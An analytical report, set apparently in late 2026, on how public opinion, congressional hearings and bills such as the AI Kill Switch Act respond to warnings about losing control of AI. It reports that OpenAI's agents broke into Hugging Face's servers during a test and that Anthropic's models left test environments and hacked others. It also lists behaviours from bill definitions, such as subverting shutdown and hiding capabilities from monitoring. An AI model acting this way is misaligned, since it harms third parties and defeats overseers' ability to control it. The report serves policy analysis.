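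Quinnipiac's polls are a fairer test, because several have asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm in mid-March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* put the share at 53% in late September. That drop is within the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error, so the share had not measurably changed despite the break-in, the employees' statement and the resignations. But the question is about daily life, and someone who has begun to fear extinction may still find chatbots useful.

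YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. By September 2026, the concerned share had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Some of the rise came well before the Hugging Face incident, since YouGov had already measured an increase among all adults between March and June 2025. The three-year comparison can't isolate the effect of a single summer.

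About half of respondents to Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company executives. Many people evidently distrust the executives in general but still think they are sincere about the risk of extinction.

### An audience at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard University, and Nate Soares measured how a single evening event affected its audience's views. At the event, on 11 March 2026, Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

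Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better at understanding human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. People answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after. They chose a band, such as 5–20% or 40–60%, for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both times.

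The audience was already worried before the event, with a median answer in the 40–60% band. Afterwards the median was in the 60–80% band, which the paper's summary reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the bands are wide, a few people near the middle can move the median by 20 points, much as happened in the surveys of AI researchers. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54.

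| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views shifted most, and they also became more confident in their answers. They may have learned something, or they may have heard a persuasive speaker but not yet a rebuttal. The views of self-described experts shifted the other way, but that result comes from two people. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour on the subject might have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

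The audience was also self-selected. Before the event, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

The study had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing Soares, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from his argument rather than from being asked again. Those who stayed to answer a second time may have liked the event more than those who left, and some may have felt pressure to give the speaker the answer he wanted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Soares also had an interest in the outcome, as the speaker, the book's co-author and the president of an institute that campaigns on this danger. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so it is unknown whether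 the new views lasted.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

According to SmarterArticles, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian after Coxon resigned that "Terminator" scenarios are a large distraction from real issues. Critics have made this complaint since the open letters. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

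Researchers ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, highlighted its effects on society today, such as bias, or described its benefits. They then rated how much various dangers worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

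This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make people worry less about another, at least straight after they read a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about Congress. A participant can rate every danger as serious, but a senator with five minutes for questions has to leave something out, and so does an editor with one front page. Still, the hearing records don't suggest that extinction dominated there either, because until the summer of 2026 senators mostly asked about elections, jobs, children and copyright.

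### Why do worried people keep using AI?

The best figures on AI use predate the warnings of September 2026, so they can't show whether anyone stopped using chatbots because of Hubinger. But they do show that use and pessimism can rise together. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, while the share who used them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Over the same period, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey in early 2026, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, although the general outlook was negative.

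The simplest reason people keep using chatbots despite the warnings is that they find them useful. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles. Giving them up would also do little about the danger Hubinger described, which comes from future systems inside the companies, and losing one customer would not slow the race. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear is losing his job to self-driving trucks, brought up *Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

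The belief also seems to carry little weight in politics. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of voters held the first view without putting AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, hardly more than among voters in general. (The percentages are rounded, so this is approximate.)

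SmarterArticles concluded that "Nothing happened" after the September warnings, citing a London protest that drew only about 300 people and a Gallup survey of national worries that did not list AI. But the protest took place in February and the survey in March, so neither could have been a response to the warnings. Gallup also asked about a fixed set of 16 problems, so respondents could not choose AI.

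Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly. The fight over data centres fits this account. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with Jain, worried that voters would not care about the larger risks until there was a crisis. Most people lost nothing in the Hugging Face incident, so it was not a crisis for them.

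## Do hearings and public statements change laws?

No US hearing or open letter has yet produced a federal law on loss of control, but members of Congress have included it in several bills, and California has included it in a law. It is hard to tell what prompted any of them, because a bill introduced a week after a hearing may have been in draft for months.

### Whom do committees invite?

House committees invite different witnesses depending on whether they have a bill to consider. Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, classified 755,540 witnesses who appeared at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. House committees invited relatively more government officials, researchers and companies when they had no bill, and relatively more labour unions, trade associations and membership groups when they had one. Ban and colleagues think a committee first wants to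 understand a problem and later wants to know who will support or oppose a particular solution.

The AI hearings roughly fit this. Most of the Senate sessions where loss of control came up were exploratory, and companies, former employees and academics did most of the talking. The New York City Council, which had bills to consider in October 2026, scheduled 14 panels with dozens of speakers, Dugan reported. If Congress starts to move a bill on loss of control, its witness lists will probably fill up with groups that know more about the cost of the rules than about whether models deceive people.

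None of the 21 people who testified in Richard Blumenthal's Senate series "Oversight of A.I." worked for a federal agency, although federal officials made up about a quarter of all the witnesses that Ban and colleagues classified. A likely reason is that few agencies had any responsibility for frontier AI yet. Divided government is a less likely reason, because Democrats held both the Senate and the White House during the series. House committees invite slightly fewer officials, and more people from think tanks and universities, when the president belongs to the other party.

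A change of majority affects hearings less than the shift from Blumenthal's to Ted Cruz's might suggest. Ban and colleagues found that House hearings under a Democratic majority included more unions and fewer trade associations, but the number of witnesses and the share of researchers stayed about the same. Josh Hawley, who chaired the "Rogue AI" hearing, is a Republican like Cruz. The interests of individual chairs seem to matter more than party, though nobody has tested this for AI.

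Congress also has less in-house expertise than it once did. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on new technologies. The two committees that had relied on it most then invited at least 24% fewer researchers. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of expert staff, whom committees need to find and prepare scientific witnesses.

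### Information or display?

Political scientists call it grandstanding when members use a hearing to send a political message. For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park paid online workers to compare pairs of statements and pick the more opinionated one. Opinionated statements were those that praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy or aimed to embarrass a witness. Park then used 3,000 of these statements and a set of statistical models to score about a million statements from 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. By this definition, Hawley's "If you break it, you pay for it" was grandstanding, while Ruben Gallego's question about how long people would be able to interpret what AI systems write was a request for information.

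The same member grandstanded more in the minority than in the majority, especially when the other party also held the White House. Park argues that members who can't pass laws make speeches to please their voters. The effect was modest, at most about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale.

*Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding in hearings about a problem than in hearings about a proposed solution. This suggests there would be a good deal of it at a hearing called "Rogue AI". But hearings on science and technology had the least grandstanding of any subject, at least until 2016.

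Members of Congress may also gain votes by grandstanding. Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) describes research by Park, which found that members who grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress tend to increase their share of the vote. Warnings about AI may win fewer votes than other speeches, since so few voters treat AI as a top issue.

These findings don't measure how much of a hearing goes to information and how much to display, because Park's scores only rank statements against one another. Display can also be useful. A senator who talks about "rogue" agents on camera may do more to get loss of control onto the agenda than one who asks a precise question about server logs.

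### What have researchers measured about AI in particular?

Nobody appears to have measured how much time any legislature has spent on loss of control. Most large collections of transcripts end too early to be used for this. *C-QUERI* (2025), for example, covers 16,130 congressional hearings with transcripts available by April 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The closest study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), covers all six hearings in Blumenthal's series, about 15 hours of testimony. It found that industry witnesses often raised three ideas that senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is unstoppable, and American AI protects American values. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. For example, Sam Altman said in May 2023 that current systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change, but two months later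 Blumenthal named both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

The idea that AI can't be stopped matters most for loss of control, because if it is true, there is little point in debating a law to slow AI down. In 2023, Blumenthal dismissed a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach blames industry influence. Her evidence is suggestive, but she quotes examples without counting how often each idea came up, and she puts industry's share at ten of sixteen participants, although 21 people testified. Her main worry is that talk of the future hides harms AI already causes, so she would probably be as critical of some extinction warnings as of the promises about cancer.

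Two other studies suggest that few lawmakers had thought much about the subject. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, one AI model looked up every member's public statements and another scored them. Only about 20 members of Congress seemed to take human-level AI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151. The study describes its scores as noisy, and members can hold views they haven't stated publicly. But the 20 include Hawley, Blumenthal, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who have all put their names to bills on loss of control. The study seems to date from before the Hugging Face incident, so these members were probably already interested by then.

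*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared a catalogue of risks from the research literature with the risks named in all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. Nearly half of the research papers discussed AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with people's, while none of the state reports did. Yet states, not Congress, have passed the laws that now bind AI companies.

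### Altman's licence

In May 2023 Altman proposed to senators that an agency license powerful AI. This is probably the best-known proposal from any AI hearing, but it led to no federal law. In July 2026 lawmakers still had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left the technology to state laws and general statutes, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). By then Altman had told another committee that requiring approval before a release would be "disastrous".

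The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This is close to what Altman wanted, but the similarity isn't evidence that his testimony influenced the bill, which came more than three years later. Regulators already approve drugs and aircraft before anyone can sell them, so Schiff could have got the idea elsewhere.

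### How do bills define loss of control?

The clearest sign of the 2023 and 2024 hearings in a bill is in Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues reprint its definition, which lists seven kinds of behaviour. An AI system might:

- act contrary to its instructions or programming;
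- break rules that its designers or operators set;
- change its operating rules or safety limits without authorisation;
- operate beyond its intended scope;
- pursue goals other than the intended ones;
- subvert "oversight or shutdown mechanisms";
- "otherwise" behave unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

On a literal reading, any one item on the list is enough, so the experimental agent that ignored a moved coin and went to where the coin used to be would count as a loss of control. But the list is ambiguous, and a court might instead take "otherwise" to mean that an item counts only if it is harmful to humanity, in which case very little would qualify.

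Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) paraphrases the trigger in Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act as a risky action that the developer did not intend.

| Definition | Must control be hard to regain? | Does the coin agent count? | Does the Hugging Face break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | No | No |
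| Risk Evaluation Act, read literally | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, as Reuters paraphrased it | No | No, because it did nothing risky | Yes, but other parts of the bill probably exclude it |

Both bills define loss of control by what a system does, whereas the scientific definition depends on whether people can regain control. The bills' approach is easier to apply, since an official can check whether a model disobeyed but may not know until much later whether control was recoverable. Its drawback is that the definitions are broad. This does little harm in a research programme, where it only means that the Department of Energy studies more kinds of failure, but in the Kill Switch Act the definition helps decide when the government can shut down a company's product. Neither bill's definition covers passive loss of control, in which no system misbehaves.

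Other parts of the Kill Switch Act are closer to researchers' concerns. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, companies would also have to report a model that sabotages a lawful shutdown order or hides a capability from monitoring. These are two of the abilities that an AI system would need to escape control, and a company could report them before it lost control of the system.

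The hearings may have shaped the Risk Evaluation Act. Hawley and Blumenthal led them, and the senators' definition of loss of control in the Act includes resistance to shutdown and evasion of oversight, both of which came up in the hearings. William Saunders had also described to them how a model might hide its misbehaviour. This overlap is stronger evidence of influence than timing alone. But Blumenthal mentioned a machine that resists being turned off in his opening remarks in July 2023, before any witness spoke that day, so the witnesses may have given him the details of an idea he already had.

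### The Kill Switch Act was older than its occasion

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp on its first page dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face reported any intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most people took the bill as a response to the break-in because Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

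In an op-ed, Lieu gave an earlier reason for the bill. On 12 June the Commerce Department had issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu objected that the government had to improvise with a trade rule. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. So the bill, which became known as a remedy for runaway AI, began at least partly with a dispute about people misusing AI models.

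The sponsors' announcement mentioned both events, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. The incident probably explains why the bill came out that week and got so much attention, but it can't explain why it was written.

Lawmakers also used OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure to support other existing proposals. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that the National Security Agency test the most powerful models before release. After the disclosure he said, "This is precisely why we need secure testing with government agencies engaged." Lewallen and colleagues describe lawmakers as sometimes having "solutions in search of a problem", and the disclosure gave them a problem to cite.

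There is also some connection between witnesses and the bill, though it is weak. One of the bill's supporters was the AI Policy Network, whose president, Mark Beall, had testified to House members in June 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Jill Tokuda asked him whether a country's loss of control could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Beall later compared the Kill Switch Act to car brakes, which let people drive faster. He was both a witness and an advocate, but this doesn't show that his testimony changed anyone's mind.

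Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill probably would not have worked in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers while taking a test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. One of the models involved was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that the attack itself took place outside the test because it happened on Hugging Face's servers, but the unreleased model would still be a problem.

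Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. The July incident supports the first objection, since even OpenAI's leaders were slow to notice it. The second assumes that companies were already competing on safety, but several of their researchers say that competition pushes companies away from safety.

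After July, incidents led to requests for hearings. On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked the Speaker to schedule hearings with Altman and Dario Amodei, MeriTalk reported. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, cited three cases in which Anthropic's models had left a test environment and hacked someone else, and said the company took months to notice. Hawley's September letter to Altman quoted Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, which ties the hearing directly to public warnings.

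### States and cities

California governs much of the AI industry. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, a bill aimed at the most extreme risks, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The next year the state passed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report.

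Stix and colleagues trace that entry to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and others, which mentioned loss of control earlier in 2025. If they are right, an expert report has so far done the most to get loss of control into law. Bommasani is one of the moderate sceptics who wrote with Sayash Kapoor, so those sceptics would also have had some influence on the law.

New York and Illinois followed. Companies covered by New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Migineishvili and colleagues note that Congress had earlier rejected a Trump administration proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten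 years. Without that vote, these laws might not exist.

The Kill Switch Act's figures appear to come from California and New York law. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and would apply to operators that earned at least $500 million from a model in the previous year. New York's law also uses a $500 million threshold, but for a developer's total revenue. Legislators often copy numbers from one another, and these similarities are at least as good a clue to the bill's origins as anything in the hearing records.

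Unlike the Senate's bills, New York City's came before the hearing. The council met in October to examine them, so the testimony can't have prompted them, but it could still affect the votes. Coxon's account of people checking AI-written code less carefully supports the bill to protect whistleblowers, because outsiders would have no other way to learn about it. The city-run kill switch is harder to defend, since the models run mostly in data centres the city doesn't govern. Speaker Julie Menin thinks the bills could become a national model.

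### What did the election change?

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and there is a decent case that this changed one bill. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, grew out of a draft they released in June, a month before the Hugging Face incident. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for audits, transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November, just over two weeks after the election, Trahan set out a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

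Lieu and other Democrats had wanted that change. Ten days earlier, he had told reporters that he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. The order of events doesn't prove a cause, and the negotiators may have been moving that way since the summer. But the loss of the Republican majority explains the revision much better than any hearing or incident in November.

The election may also decide what happens to the Kill Switch Act, which was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November. He says the bill could pass before the current Congress ends. If it doesn't, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu will have more say over what reaches a vote.

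Transformer describes three federal proposals as the main ones in early December, and none is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What is distinctive | Would it have reached OpenAI's test in July? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | No binding federal safety standards | Perhaps, through evaluations |
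| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not the approval rule, since the test came before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on the pace of progress | Yes, if evaluators had been in the building |

The SAFE AI Act most closely matches what Marius Hobbhahn, Paul Ohm and Daniel Kokotajlo asked the Senate for in September. But Amodei's essay and the July statement by company employees had already raised some of the same ideas, and anyone drafting a bill that autumn would have met them several times. The evidence therefore shows only that the hearing came before the draft. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is after the date by which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet.

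### The White House Accord

The year's most concrete promises came from a voluntary deal, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which company leaders signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

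The companies' own statements explain the content of the agreement better than the "Rogue AI" hearing a day after the signing or the midterms five weeks after it, though someone could credit either because of the timing. In mid-September, Amodei and Altman had both promised to admit outside evaluators, so two of the signers were agreeing to something close to what they had already offered. The incidents had made it hard for the White House not to respond, and a voluntary response suited a president who opposes rules that "stifle" AI.

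The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without an agreed list of what to check. Companies that miss either date face no penalty, and only Congress or a state could add one.
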